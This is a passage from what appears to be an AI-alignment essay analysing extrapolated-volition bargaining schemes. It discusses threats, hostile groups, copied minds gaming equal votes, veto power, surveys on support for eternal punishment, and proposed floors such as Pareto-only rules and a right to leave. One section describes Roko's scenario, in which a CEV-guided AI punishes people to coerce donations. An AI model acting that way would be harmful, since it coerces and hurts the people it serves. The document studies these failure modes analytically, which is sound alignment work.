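Refusing to yield to threats also requires some agreement about who is threatening whom. If two drivers in a game of chicken have each resolved never to yield to threats, and each sees the other's refusal to swerve as a threat, they will crash. The delegates in a CEV would need a shared baseline to avoid this, so the designer would again have to choose the disagreement point.

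### Becoming hostile for the reward

A CEV that ignored bluffs but made concessions to sincere hostility would give people a reason to become sincerely hostile. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers a similar danger for bargains over the long-term future. It argues that a near-best future could come about even though few possible futures come close to the best. One route is trade between groups with different values.

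But groups might bind themselves, or change their own values, so that they produce things others hate unless they receive more resources. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, such threats might be quite hard to prevent, and if nobody prevents them, the future could easily lose much of its value or even end up worse than nothing.

In PCEV, the reward for becoming hostile depends on the bargaining rule. If hostile people have all the bargaining power and the harm ratio is 99, a convert could get up to 100 times an equal share of resources. Under the Nash rule with fixed votes, a lone convert in a population of 8 billion gains only about a hundred-millionth of an equal share. Movements have much more to gain, because each member's bonus grows with the size of the group. At the same harm ratio, a hostile group could take all the resources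 once it made up a little under 10% of the population, and each member would then get about ten times an equal share.

Extrapolation should prevent some of this. A man who talked himself into hatred to get a larger share would understand his motive if he knew himself fully, and like Fred he might disown the result. The tactic could also defeat its purpose, since a man who really came to hate would want his victims to suffer and might no longer care much about the resources he was after.

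Neither obstacle would stop people from teaching hatred to their children. The children would hold it sincerely, with no hidden motive for extrapolation to uncover, and any who endorsed it on reflection would count as hostile participants. A designer could extrapolate from the values people held at an earlier date, before anyone had a reason to change those values to influence CEV. But beliefs also change for good reasons, and a cut-off would discard those changes too unless extrapolation reproduced them.

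### Voting more than once

Wei Dai described an easier method that requires no change of values. In his story, set in 2045, the Singularity Institute is a week away from running CEV. Its rival, Dr. Evil, can't build a superintelligence in time, but he can make a digital copy of his own brain. CEV gives every human equal weight, so he makes a trillion copies. He has the storage for only a few hundred separate minds, but the copies are so similar that they compress into little more space than one. To stop CEV from counting them as a single person, he gives each copy a slightly different experience.

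A trillion copies would leave 8 billion other people with 0.8% of the total weight. Dr. Evil would need far fewer to exploit the random-dictator baseline. About 81 million copies would make up 1% of the population, which is enough to take the entire future if the harm ratio is 99 and the copies have all the bargaining power.

Bounded utility offers little protection here. A floor only sets the share of the population that a hostile group needs, and a person who can make copies can make enough to reach it. When the AI adds up utilities instead, a trillion copies, each with utility capped at 1, can have the same effect as a single utility monster.

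Readers suggested several remedies. The AI could group similar minds together and give each group roughly one vote, but most ordinary people are similar to each other, so this would give eccentrics enormous influence. It could weight minds by how much computing time they use or how much distinct experience they have had, which favours whoever can afford more computing. It could consult all possible human minds instead of existing ones, but the designers would have to define a human mind, and their definition could decide the outcome.

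A list of everyone alive on an earlier date would exclude the copies. Wei Dai asked why a date such as 2000 would be fair to groups that had grown slowly before then, and whether 1900 would be any fairer. He also asked what makes Dr. Evil's increase less legitimate than earlier population growth. These are reasonable objections to the fairness of any particular date. For security, though, the date only needs to come before anyone could make copies or expected to gain by making them, and a recent date would exclude few people born in the ordinary way.

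The copies might fight, as one reader expected, since each would want to rule. But copies who know they think alike could also agree to share power, or Dr. Evil could choose a wish they can all satisfy together, such as punishing his enemies.

### Deleting strategic concerns

An instruction that Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital for another purpose might also help against threats. One of his safeguards gives extrapolated versions of the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote on the result of everyone's CEV. An extrapolated person who knew about this check might adjust their wishes to pass it. Yudkowsky's solution is to extrapolate the person as though they had no worry about being checked.

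He says this is necessary because of *updateless decision theory* (UDT). A UDT agent chooses the policy with the best results, counting the policy's effects on anyone who predicts it. The contributors' vote could therefore shape people's wishes even if the contributors never rejected anything. He also removes the contributors' own strategic reasons, such as hoping that rejecting the first result would get them a better one.

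A designer could try to extend the instruction to threats by deleting any thought about how other people will respond to a wish. A tactical threat would then have no purpose, because its maker would no longer expect it to change anyone's behaviour. This deletion would not affect Dr. Evil's copies or sincere fanatics.

Deletion would also miss hostility that people had adopted for gain. A movement's founders may have planned their hostility as a strategy, but the children who inherit it have no strategic thoughts to delete. The AI would have to trace the history of each value and remove those with a strategic origin. This could remove far too much, since people also learn loyalty, and anger at being cheated, partly because these affect how others treat them.

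In a parliament, delegates who can't consider how others will respond also can't trade, which is how a minority protects what it cares about most. The AI would have to delete threats and leave offers alone, so it would need a reliable way to tell them apart. A rule that adds up utilities avoids this problem because nobody needs to negotiate. Under that rule, deleting delegates' ability to anticipate responses could stop them from exaggerating their wishes.

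### Influence in proportion to power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to equal weights in a comment on Arbital. He asked why, if the purpose is to avoid conflict, we shouldn't give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. He illustrated the difficulty with a newly appointed dictator of the world who doesn't want to be a jerk. People would justifiably object whether the dictator redistributed all resources equally or did nothing.

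Christiano accepted that a superintelligence would create enough wealth that people who just want happy, normal lives would not need to fight over shares. In the terms used here, their utility has an upper bound that takes few resources to reach. But many people also have wishes about the world as a whole, and those wishes compete for the same resources.

Whether Christiano's proposal rewards threats depends on what counts as defecting. Suppose a company could leave the project and build a rival AI worth 3% of the future to it. Giving the company 3% compensates it for the opportunity it gives up. A government that could only sabotage the project, and would gain nothing from doing so, has no such opportunity. But it could threaten to defect unless it gets more influence, and if the proposal then gives it more weight, the proposal rewards its ability to do damage.

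Such payments could be very large. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's model to many people by considering every way they could split into two opposing coalitions. In one of their examples, everyone, including a single regulator, gets 1 if the regulator approves and 0 otherwise. With one other person, the regulator gets no more than an equal share, because refusing hurts both equally. With two others, the regulator gets 44% of the total instead of a third. The regulator's share falls towards 25% as the number of people grows, but among 8 billion people that is about 2 billion times an equal share.

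Nobody in this example can fall below neutral, so the harm ratio is 0. In PCEV, a ratio of 0 would remove all reward for hostility, but it does not help here because the regulator can prevent everyone from getting the good outcome.

The regulators' share depends heavily on how vetoes are arranged. Two regulators get 42% between them if both must approve, but only 8.5% if approval from either is enough. Penalties for obstruction also matter. If a regulator expects a penalty worth half of the lost output for blocking approval, its share falls from 25% to about 6%.

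A project that adopted power-based weights would therefore want as few vetoes as possible, and would want using one to require a large sacrifice. It would also have to fix the weights before people knew about the rule. Otherwise everyone would have a reason to acquire a veto, and the rule would encourage the conflict it was meant to prevent.

Equal weights give no such reward, but they may leave powerful people wanting to stop the project. Arbital defends counting everyone alive partly because it is a simple rule that people could settle on without a long negotiation. This helps if bargaining over exceptions might itself start a race to build the first superintelligence, but people who would lose influence may still reject the rule.

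### Giving threats a harmless target

Other researchers have tried to reduce the harm done when a threat fails and is carried out. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes that an agent adopt an additional goal, so that others threaten that goal instead of the agent's original ones. In his example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere. Alice may still pay him, but if she doesn't, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

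The surrogate must rarely occur naturally, so that it doesn't distract Alice from her other goals. It must also be separate from those goals, or Bob could threaten both at once. And it should leave threats about as profitable as before. If threatening Alice becomes more profitable, more people will do it, and if it becomes less profitable, threateners may punish her for the change by targeting her original goals.

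Credibility is a harder problem, since Bob will threaten the sphere only if he believes Alice cares about it. He may suspect a trick, and if Alice really does come to care about the sphere, she has a reason to hide it, because anyone who finds out can use the sphere against her. She would find it easier to announce the change before making it. AI systems might have less trouble with credibility, because one system could simulate another to check its goals, or designers could build in the surrogate goal from the start.

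Alice's change of values may not last either. Yudkowsky objects that once she is truly afraid of spheres, she has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal or delete this one. Baumann replies that she could also come to care about keeping her new values, and that an agent following updateless decision theory can adopt a policy of taking threats involving spheres seriously without changing its values.

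Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalise the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. They consider people who act through representatives, and they look for instructions to the representatives that leave everyone at least as well off as the original instructions would have. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* continues this work, partly because early advanced AIs might make incompatible demands in negotiations with catastrophic stakes.

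A CEV could avoid much of the credibility problem, since its designers can show every delegate's utility function to the others. Surrogates would then be a reasonable precaution if the delegates could make tactical threats. Surrogates would do little against Cederborg's fanatics, who want heretics to suffer and have no interest in platinum. But a surrogate might distract those of Yudkowsky's "spoilants" who want to invert other people's utility functions, whatever those contain.

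Baumann also mentions a proposal by Stuart Armstrong to cut off an agent's utility function at a certain level, which amounts to adding a floor. The floor limits what Bob can demand, while a surrogate makes the result harmless if he carries out his threat.

### When the AI makes the threat

In a 2010 post, Roko suggested that an AI guided by CEV might itself punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. The motive would be benevolent, since fear of punishment might lead people to give more, which could save many lives. The AI would not yet exist when people decided how much to give, so the threat could work only if they predicted it and responded.

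The usual reply is that punishment would come too late to change anyone's donations, so a benevolent AI would gain nothing by hurting them. An updateless AI might reject this argument, because it would consider how people's predictions of its behavior affect their donations. But a policy of punishing non-donors is useful only if enough people would give in. The AI has no reason to threaten someone who would refuse to donate anyway, and since it doesn't value hurting people in itself, refusal works here as it does against a bluffing blackmailer.

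Yudkowsky deleted the post. He told Roko that such an AI could have a motive to carry out the blackmail only if someone thought about the AI in enough detail. He later said he had never believed the post was right about CEV, but had worried that similar ideas might be dangerous.

Roko's scenario also requires people's extrapolated wishes to endorse the punishment. The potential victims would have a say in any CEV that includes everyone, and few others would seem to have much reason to want them hurt once the AI existed. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules would probably block this harm. But in PCEV, any participant who sincerely wanted non-donors punished could still demand something in return for giving up the punishment.

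## How many people want others harmed, and how bad harm can be

The calculations so far have used invented numbers for the hostile share p and the harm ratio H, most often 1% and 99. Together, p and H set the ceiling, p(1 + H), on what a hostile group can extract in PCEV. Surveys and experiments offer some evidence about p, although they record how participants answer now, not how they would answer after long reflection. We have much less evidence about H.

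### Support for eternal punishment

Researchers studying the long-term risks of ideological fanaticism surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and asked almost directly about the wish that Cederborg gives his fanatics. They asked whether people should create hell if it did not exist, so that all evil people would suffer extremely forever. They also asked how long the worst people should be in unbearable pain, with eleven possible answers ending in "Forever", and what share of humanity deserves such pain forever.

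The researchers excluded about two thirds of the sample, for reasons such as failed attention checks. They then counted the respondents who agreed with creating hell, chose "Forever" and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. These made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The shares were slightly lower, at 7–11% and 16–23%, when the first question asked whether respondents would create such a system themselves.

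Someone clicking at random would meet the three conditions about 4% of the time, so random answers can't explain most of this. Hasty reading might explain more, since people who earn money by finishing surveys quickly may treat any question about evil people as a chance to condemn them. In Pakistan, where only 13% of the original sample passed the checks, 51% agreed with creating hell, but only half of those also chose "Forever". Answers that conflict this much on such similar questions are poor evidence of settled wishes.

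The formula also assumes that hostile people want everyone else hurt, but most respondents had fewer victims in mind. More than half thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, but only a quarter put the figure at 7% or higher. Suppose that 10% of people each want to punish 7% of the others and would give the rest a good future. An ordinary person who can't tell whom they would pick faces the same risk as if 0.7% of people wanted to punish everyone. That person would accept a neutral outcome only if H were at least about 142, compared with 9 if the whole 10% wanted to punish everyone. But people with unpopular beliefs can often tell whether they would be picked, and anyone whom all of the hostile people would punish faces the full 10% risk.

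A rougher estimate treats support for ideological violence as a sign of fanaticism. Polls on religious violence, combined with guesses about extreme nationalists and revolutionary communists, suggest that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, are fanatics. The guess for extreme nationalists ranges from 50 million to 400 million. Many of the people counted as fanatics may support violence as a means to an end, and might be satisfied if their enemies converted or moved away.

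### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists have tested whether people will pay to harm others, since answering a survey costs nothing. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) let participants give up some of their own money to "burn" other people's. According to Innovations Report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62% did so. But some participants had received an undeserved gift, and Jeon and Mago (2026) note in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* that those who were unfairly worse off were more likely to burn money, so they may have been objecting to the inequality.

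Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* describes a version that resembles the random-dictator baseline. All participants decided how much to burn, and the experimenter then carried out only one participant's decision, chosen at random. Almost half chose to burn money, which eliminated about 23% of the other participants' earnings.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, removed inequality as a motive by giving both players in a pair the same amount on average. Over several rounds, each could destroy the other's money at no cost and for no gain. When victims could see what had happened, players destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In another version, chance sometimes destroyed money too, which let players hide what they had done. The rate rose to almost 40%.

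Some of these players may have acted out of fear, since their partners could destroy money too. In a later one-round version, a quarter of participants destroyed money when they could hide it, and more than half of those expected their partner to do the same. Someone who attacks only out of fear would stop once they were safe, so they are not hostile in the sense that matters here. Jeon and Mago describe four experiments in which only one player could do damage. The shares of participants who did were 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5%.

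The share of people who destroy money depends heavily on the setting. In experiments with over 10,000 people, including nationally representative samples, about 4% destroyed money when deciding alone and 13% when deciding in a group. In another experiment, describing the money as common property cut destruction almost to zero. In a different one, 22% of participants destroyed money, but nobody did if the players had hugged first.

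*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' money in 29% of decisions. The average ranged from 14% in games about cooperation to 60% in games where two players take turns stealing from each other. It found no sign that a preference for publishing striking results had inflated these figures.

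These experiments show that some people will harm a stranger for no material gain, and even pay to do it. They are weak evidence about people's considered wishes, because the stakes are small and a hug or a change of wording can remove the behaviour. People also seem to treat pain differently from money. PsyPost's *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014) reports an experiment with 80 pairs of adults, who on average gave up twice as much money to spare a stranger pain as to spare themselves, even though their choices were secret.

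Experiments of this size also could not show that p is low enough to be safe. Even if none of the 24,086 participants had destroyed anything, the true share of people willing to do so could plausibly have been as high as 1 in 8,000. If H were about 8,000, a group making up that share of the population could bring everyone else down to neutral, provided the group had all the bargaining power.

### Whether hostility would survive reflection

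For CEV, p is the share of people who would still want others harmed after extrapolation. One view is that hardly anyone would, because people who call for eternal torture are confused and would drop the idea if they thought it through. Fred's hatred of Steve disappears in this way, although Fred disapproved of it from the start.

Cederborg disagrees, and explained why in comments under Wei Dai's post *Managing risks while trying to do good*. He distinguishes the story that hell exists from the moral judgement that heretics deserve to go there. People have always made up stories about how the world works, but it worries him that people in many cultures heard this one and felt it described how the world *should* work. If the judgement doesn't depend on the story, learning that there is no hell wouldn't change it.

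Wei Dai replied that such values are largely a product of status games, and that there is a big chance they are errors and not what people truly value. Cederborg answered that people wrote long private diary entries about whether they themselves deserved hell, and took it for granted that heretics do, which suggests they were not just performing for others. But he acknowledged that a diarist might have hoped someone would read the diary, or might have written it to get into a state of mind that made their remorse look genuine. He also accepted that extrapolating such a person might produce someone who finds hell abhorrent. Wei Dai did not want to rely on the values being errors, and Cederborg thought any design should allow for the possibility that people mean what they say.

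Extrapolation might even make some people more extreme, since it brings them closer to the people they wish to be. Cederborg imagines Gregg, who wishes to be a perfect believer and never compromise with heretics. The extrapolated Gregg gives the highest utility to the world that his sacred texts demand and the lowest to every other world. Because he refuses to bargain, he would normally have no direct influence in PCEV. He would have more influence under a rule that puts everyone's utilities on the same range and adds them up, as would other people who sort all futures into two classes.

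Many people say they would put their faith before evidence. In the World Values Survey, about 30% of Americans said they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science, and over 90% of Pakistanis said religion is always right in such conflicts. But people who are certain of their religion should expect more knowledge to confirm it, so they may have no objection to an honest extrapolation. If the extrapolation showed they were wrong, they might keep or give up the moral judgements that came with their religion.

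### The dispute over dictators

A related debate in 2026 was about what a dictator would do with a superintelligence. Habryka (2026) argued in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that even Putin's extrapolated wishes would probably lead to a good future. Dictators have to crush rivals and buy off cronies to stay in power, and a secure dictator would no longer need to. The competition for power also selects mainly for competence, and someone with a badly broken mind would struggle to win it. Putin has friends too, and almost certainly people he loves and wishes well.

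Habryka's hardest case is a ruler who wants revenge. If Putin hated a man called Bob, he could have Bob tortured forever, and he could do the same to thousands of other enemies. Habryka thinks the good in the rest of the universe would outweigh this, unless the ruler also created new victims, such as trillions of copies of Bob. He thinks that would take a fanaticism that people in power can rarely allow themselves.

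Several commenters were less optimistic. One suggested that a religious zealot might come to value hell for its own sake, as part of a just world, and would still want it after losing faith in God. Another pointed out that a ruler with a superintelligence would in effect be a god, and might feel entitled to judge people as one. Habryka replied that almost anyone with an intact mind would rather have true beliefs than false ones, and that it would take a very strong commitment to keep believing in hell while knowing everything.

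Some people also enjoy having power over others in a way that admiration can't replace. A commenter hoped that sadists really want only the feeling, which an AI could give them without any victims. Habryka doubted this, because the same reasoning would reduce every wish to a wish for pleasure. Another worry was that a selfish ruler might not care about filling the universe with happy people, so the few he kept around to terrorise could be a large part of everyone who existed. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children and grandchildren, and that this would fill the universe in time.

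Habryka was more than 90% confident about Putin. But PCEV includes everyone, so good odds for each person are far from enough. If 99.9% of 8 billion people were benign, 8 million would not be, and two such people might be enough to make a rule requiring everyone's consent fail. Habryka also counts a future as good on balance even if thousands of people are tortured in it. In PCEV those people would have delegates, who would concede a great deal to prevent the torture.

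Another participant in the debate guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once they are free from the pressures of ordinary life, and that the figure might be 10% among those who reach power. These are only guesses, but they concern how people would behave without those pressures, which the surveys and experiments do not measure.

### Suffering and happiness

The harm ratio H measures preferences, not feelings, but if a person's H is high, the main reason is probably their dread of extreme pain. Natural selection may have favoured pain strong enough to override everything else, and pleasure that is less intense, because an animal that fails to escape a predator loses every future chance to reproduce, while one more meal or mating usually adds little. This suggests that H is above 1 for most people, but it doesn't show whether H is 10 or 10,000.

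Asking people about gambles won't establish how bad harm can be, because they can answer sensibly only about outcomes they can imagine, and they can't imagine Cederborg's maximum punishment. The money-burning experiments don't help either, because the worst outcome for participants is going home with nothing, which is roughly neutral.

In a thought experiment from the debate over dictators, a wonderful life is interrupted by a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Many people would probably accept such a life. If the value of a life is the sum of its moments, their choice implies that a moment of torture is at most about three trillion times as bad as a moment of the wonderful life is good. This intuition does little to narrow the range, because a ratio of 8 billion is already enough for a single hostile person to outweigh everyone else.

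The person Habryka gave this example to rejected the assumption that moments simply add up, because endless torture might be worse than the same amount of torture in isolated instants. They also thought preventing the eternal torture of thousands of people matters more than creating an enormous amount of happiness. Anyone who holds that view has a very high H, whatever scientists discover about pain and pleasure.

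One reply to the evolutionary argument is that it doesn't apply to designed minds. A superintelligence could create minds whose greatest joys are as intense as their worst pains. That could bring H down to about 1, where a small hostile group gains very little.

This would matter most to participants who care about the total welfare of all minds, since most future minds might be designed. It would matter less to people who care mainly about themselves and their families, because their H would fall only if they were willing to be redesigned and valued the extra happiness enough. A hostile designer could also create minds that suffer more than any evolved creature.

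Habryka thinks suffering probably exists because it served an evolutionary purpose, so a mind built from scratch for another purpose wouldn't inherit it. The ideal cow for producing meat, for example, would be a mass of fat and muscle that feels nothing. This is a reason to expect less suffering as a by-product of other goals. But it offers little protection from people who want suffering for its own sake, because they would deliberately build minds that can suffer, or hurt people who already exist.

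### Combining the two numbers

The last column of the table shows how high H must be for p(1 + H) to reach 1, the point at which a hostile group with all the bargaining power can take everything. No one has measured people's actual harm ratios. The measured shares come from people's present answers and choices, so using them to estimate p after extrapolation is a guess.

| Hostile share p | Basis for the figure | H at which p(1 + H) reaches 1 |
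|---|---|---|
| 29% | Measured: decisions to destroy money, from Karakostas and colleagues | 2.4 |
| 11% | Measured: lowest national result for creating hell in the punishment survey | 8.1 |
| 4% | Measured: people who destroyed money when deciding alone | 24 |
| 1% | Guessed: people with more sadism than empathy when free from pressure | 99 |
| 0.1% | Guessed: no data | 999 |
| 1 in a million | Guessed: no data | 999,999 |

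## Setting a floor on how badly anyone may be treated

Nobody knows how bad harm could be, so a designer can't rely on a low harm ratio. The designer could instead limit what the AI may do to people. Delegates would keep their people's real preferences, with whatever bounds those have, but they could no longer bargain over the worst outcomes.

### A dictator who may only make improvements

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, David Dalrymple (2023), an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, makes a proposal of this kind. He outlines a plan for AI systems that carry out limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, until a timer shuts them down. This would give people more time to work on harder problems like CEV. He thinks any plan of such importance should come as close as possible to a fair *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, each by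 their own preferences. To find one, he would use Nash's bargaining solution with the random-dictator baseline.

Cederborg objected that a few fanatics could dominate this bargain, as in PCEV. Dalrymple replied that the randomly selected dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Torture would leave heretics worse off than in that world, so a fanatical dictator could not choose it.

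If the world without superintelligence is the neutral outcome, worth 0, the floor prevents a hostile winner from pushing an ordinary person below 0, so the harm ratio among permitted outcomes is 0. The most that the hostile group can extract therefore falls from p(1 + H) to p, its proportional share. With p at 1% and H at 99, it falls from everything to 1%. The division of bargaining power also stops mattering, because the hostile group already expects p from the lottery and the others will concede no more than p.

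The floor only rules out outcomes that are worse for someone than the world without superintelligence. If that world would be terrible, for instance because of a war, an outcome far worse than people's present lives could still count as an improvement.

The calculation also assumes that the rule permits the outcome ordinary people like best. But the rule protects everyone from what they themselves consider a loss, and some people consider other people's happiness a loss, so the rule may forbid that outcome.

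### How two people can block everything

Cederborg imagines two believers who want heretics hurt and would not tolerate an AI that spares heretics, whatever the believers got in return. Their religions define heresy differently, and everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. Improving anyone's life therefore makes the world worse for at least one believer, so an AI restricted to Pareto improvements cannot act.

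A later version needs only one such believer. He thinks a superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no superintelligence than one that neglects this duty. Any heretic who objects to being punished rejects every AI that punishes heretics, so no AI is acceptable to them both.

Cederborg argues that this morality combines common attitudes. Many people would condemn a witness who could safely report a terrible crime but chose not to, many think that bad people deserve punishment, and many care who holds power for reasons unrelated to their own comfort. Economists can ignore such views when they call a policy a Pareto improvement, because nobody expects economic policy to satisfy people who want heretics in hell. Dalrymple's rule would give each of those people an absolute veto.

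Bounding utility does not remove the veto, and an upper bound can make it impossible to compensate someone for giving up his veto. Suppose the believer's utility is bounded in both directions. An AI that spares heretics lowers his utility by 1 unit, and no quantity of resources can raise it by more than 0.5, so no offer of resources can win his consent. If his utility rose without limit as he gained resources, some quantity would be enough to win his consent, although the universe might not contain that much.

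The veto doesn't require hostility either. In another of Cederborg's examples, builders in ancient Egypt used the stones of a ruined temple for a newer one, which later fell into ruin too. One man thinks any AI able to rebuild the older temple must do so, and another thinks the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no AI in charge than one that makes the wrong choice. Most people would accept either temple, but these two men can together block every action, even if the rule ignores all preferences about other people.

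An AI that does nothing hurts nobody, so this failure is much milder than PCEV's, but it leaves the future to whoever builds the next AI. Dalrymple asks only for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, so designers following his proposal might overrule a few holdouts. Cederborg expects that people who can just barely be bribed would then dominate the outcome. He thinks their demands would mainly concern how other people must live, rather than resources.

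### What resentment earns

A commenter doubted that the set of Pareto improvements would be empty, because fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. In their example, nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each. The AI can make twenty more cakes and can also torture people. A heretic's score is their own cakes minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic's score is his own cakes, plus the heretics' torture, minus the heretics' cakes, so he starts at 1 − 9 = −8.

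If the AI gives the fanatic eleven more cakes and each heretic one more, he has 12 and they have 18 between them. His score rises to −6 and each heretic's rises from 1 to 2, so everyone gains without anyone being tortured.

The commenter admitted that this split isn't especially fair. A fair split of two new cakes each would break the rule, because it would lower the fanatic's score to 3 − 27 = −24. Without torture, his score rises by one point for each new cake he gets and falls by one for each new cake a heretic gets. Any permitted split must therefore give him at least as many new cakes as all the heretics together, so the heretics, who make up 90% of the population, can get at most half of what the AI produces.

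Dalrymple's lottery produces the commenter's split. If the fanatic wins, he takes all twenty cakes. A heretic who wins can take ten but must leave the other ten for the fanatic. The fanatic expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 cakes and each heretic expects 0.1 × 10 = 1, and no other deal is at least as good for everyone.

If torture were impossible, the heretics would do better under the unrestricted lottery, where everyone would expect two cakes and an equal split would be the only acceptable deal. With the restriction, each heretic gets only one. The restriction helps them when the fanatic could otherwise inflict enough torture. Suppose that, as an unrestricted dictator, he could inflict torture as bad for each heretic as losing t cakes. Without the restriction, the Nash rule would then give each heretic 2 − 0.055t cakes, which is less than one when t is above about 18. A superintelligence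 could presumably do much worse than that, so the heretics probably need the restriction.

But the restriction rewards resentment. If the fanatic minds a heretic's cake r times as much as he values one of his own, the heretics can share at most 1/(1 + r) of the new cakes. That maximum is half when r is 1 and one in twenty when r is 19. In the limiting case, where the believer can't be bought, they get none.

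Some people may resent others this much. The commenter cited a survey in which more than 20% of people said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two. Anyone who means this has an r of at least a half towards that person, and an r of a half would limit the disliked group to two thirds of the new cakes. The survey is weak evidence, because respondents didn't have to take the punch and the question was about one disliked person, not a large group.

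The share left for the heretics also shrinks as more people are resentful, because each resentful person needs separate compensation. If two of the ten people were fanatics who didn't resent each other, the eight heretics could share at most a third of the new cakes. If 1% of 8 billion people felt this way about the total gain of the other 99%, that 99% could share about one part in 80 million. These figures depend on each fanatic minding the heretics' total gain. A fanatic who minded only the average heretic's gain, as much as he valued his own, would lose nothing from an equal split.

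The floor doesn't rule out all torture, because a Pareto improvement depends on each person's overall score. With the commenter's numbers, everyone prefers a deal without torture, since the fanatic would rather have extra cake. But suppose he valued a unit of torture as much as three of his own cakes. Giving one of his new cakes to a heretic would lower his score by two points, and one unit of torture for that heretic would raise it by three. The heretic's score would stay the same, so both would accept the change.

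A floor on well-being would avoid rewarding resentment. The fanatic's life goes better when he has more cake, so he would have no grounds to object when heretics get more too. Dalrymple mentions well-being, but he wants improvements both by that standard and by people's own preferences, so the fanatic would keep his veto. Dropping the preference requirement would let the designers decide what counts as a good life for everybody, which CEV was supposed to avoid.

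### Whether the veto would survive reflection

The commenter later estimated a 20% chance that believers of this kind would leave no Pareto improvements, and gave three reasons for thinking this unlikely. The commenter gave a 20% chance that such beliefs would not survive extrapolation, perhaps because they were incoherent or because there is an objective morality. The other two estimates were a 50% chance that some improvements would respect the beliefs, and an 80% chance that a parliament of minds who knew everything and had reflected for eternity would find some ingenious solution. If these were independent, the chance that all three failed would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%, but the commenter warned that the figures were neither stable nor precise.

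Cederborg replied to the first point that extrapolation would have to change every such person, since even one who kept these values would have a veto. If one person in a billion kept them, eight people alive today would have one. He also doubted that discovering an objective morality would change someone who cared more about his own values than about being objectively right.

On the second point, the commenter had suggested creating an AI that couldn't punish heretics and so had no duty to, or creating many AIs of human ability, none of which would determine the world's fate. Cederborg replied that the believer would blame the first AI, since building a successor that can't punish is morally the same as not punishing, and filling the world with human-level AIs is itself a way of determining its fate.

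In reply to the third point, Cederborg says that the AI works out which actions are permitted before the delegates start to negotiate, when nothing in the system is trying to make the list longer. If delegates could add to the list by clever means, the fanatics' delegates could add punishments to it. This seems right for the rule as stated, so the commenter's most optimistic figure applies to a different design.

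The commenter then suggested comparing each action with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. The believer could no longer object to the AI's existence, because it would exist in both cases. Cederborg replied that a slightly different believer would not regard an inactive AI as a person. He would tolerate it until it acted, then condemn it for sparing heretics. The commenter found this believer less convincing but agreed that there would probably be no Pareto improvements if some people simply wanted others to be worse off.

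### A right to leave

The commenter who raised bounded utility under Cederborg's 2023 post suggested two other protections. People could ask the AI to delete all knowledge of them from other minds, so that nobody could refer to them. The AI would also be forbidden to bring about any outcome that includes someone who doesn't consent to being in it, and suicide would always be allowed.

The right to die limits how badly the AI can treat a person, because anyone who finds life worse than death can choose to die. For someone who cares only about their own life, the worst outcome is then death, plus whatever happens to them before they can use that right.

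Suppose somebody would accept at most a 10% risk of death for a 90% chance of the best future. Their harm ratio is 9, and a hostile 1% of the population could extract at most 10% of what that person stands to gain. The hostile group could take everything only from people who would refuse more than a 1% risk of death even for the best possible future. Some people probably feel that way, but the ratio no longer depends on how much pain a superintelligence could invent. This floor also doesn't make any delegate misrepresent anybody, unlike one that designers impose on delegates' utilities.

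However, the exit has to work. An AI would still have enormous leverage if it could hurt someone for a subjective century before they managed to ask for death, or alter a victim's mind until they wanted to stay.

How much more the consent rule offers depends on what happens when someone refuses. If refusal returns everyone to a world without superintelligence, each person has a veto, so a believer who refuses to live under an AI that spares heretics can block it for everyone. If refusal means death, a hostile dictator can offer people lives barely better than dying.

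A right to leave also gives less protection to people who care about others. A mother who dies can't protect her children, and if she expects someone to hurt them, her own death is not the worst outcome on her scale. Cederborg made a similar point about his fanatics, whose lesser punishment for a heretic was to hurt minds that the heretic had been made to care about. He said the AI could do this even if the heretics were no longer around.

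The consent rule seems to block that version of the punishment, since it covers every entity and the created minds could leave too. To get around the rule, a hostile designer would have to create minds that suffer and still choose to exist. Cederborg described such a mind in a later debate.

He thinks deleting people's knowledge of a heretic would not help, because the fanatics want all heretics punished, including any they have never heard of.

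### Separate utopias

Another way to protect people from each other is to keep them apart. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggested giving each person a private utopia, built by an AI advocate that represents their extrapolated wishes. Some basic rules would apply in every utopia, forbidding unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoyed it, and stopping people from using their utopias as weapons.

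If people cared only about their own utopias, hostile participants would have no leverage, because they would get their share of the resources and could not affect anybody else. Roko argued that the real world gives some support for the hope that people are like this. Most crimes involve people who live near each other, and people rarely pursue vendettas against someone on another continent.

Cederborg assumed that the AI enforced all the rules perfectly and looked for a harm the rules still permit. In his example, Bob doesn't want anyone to suffer but thinks it essential that an ethical AI build his utopia. Bob thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Under the rules, Bob's advocate may not torture anyone and may create only minds that enthusiastically consent to being created.

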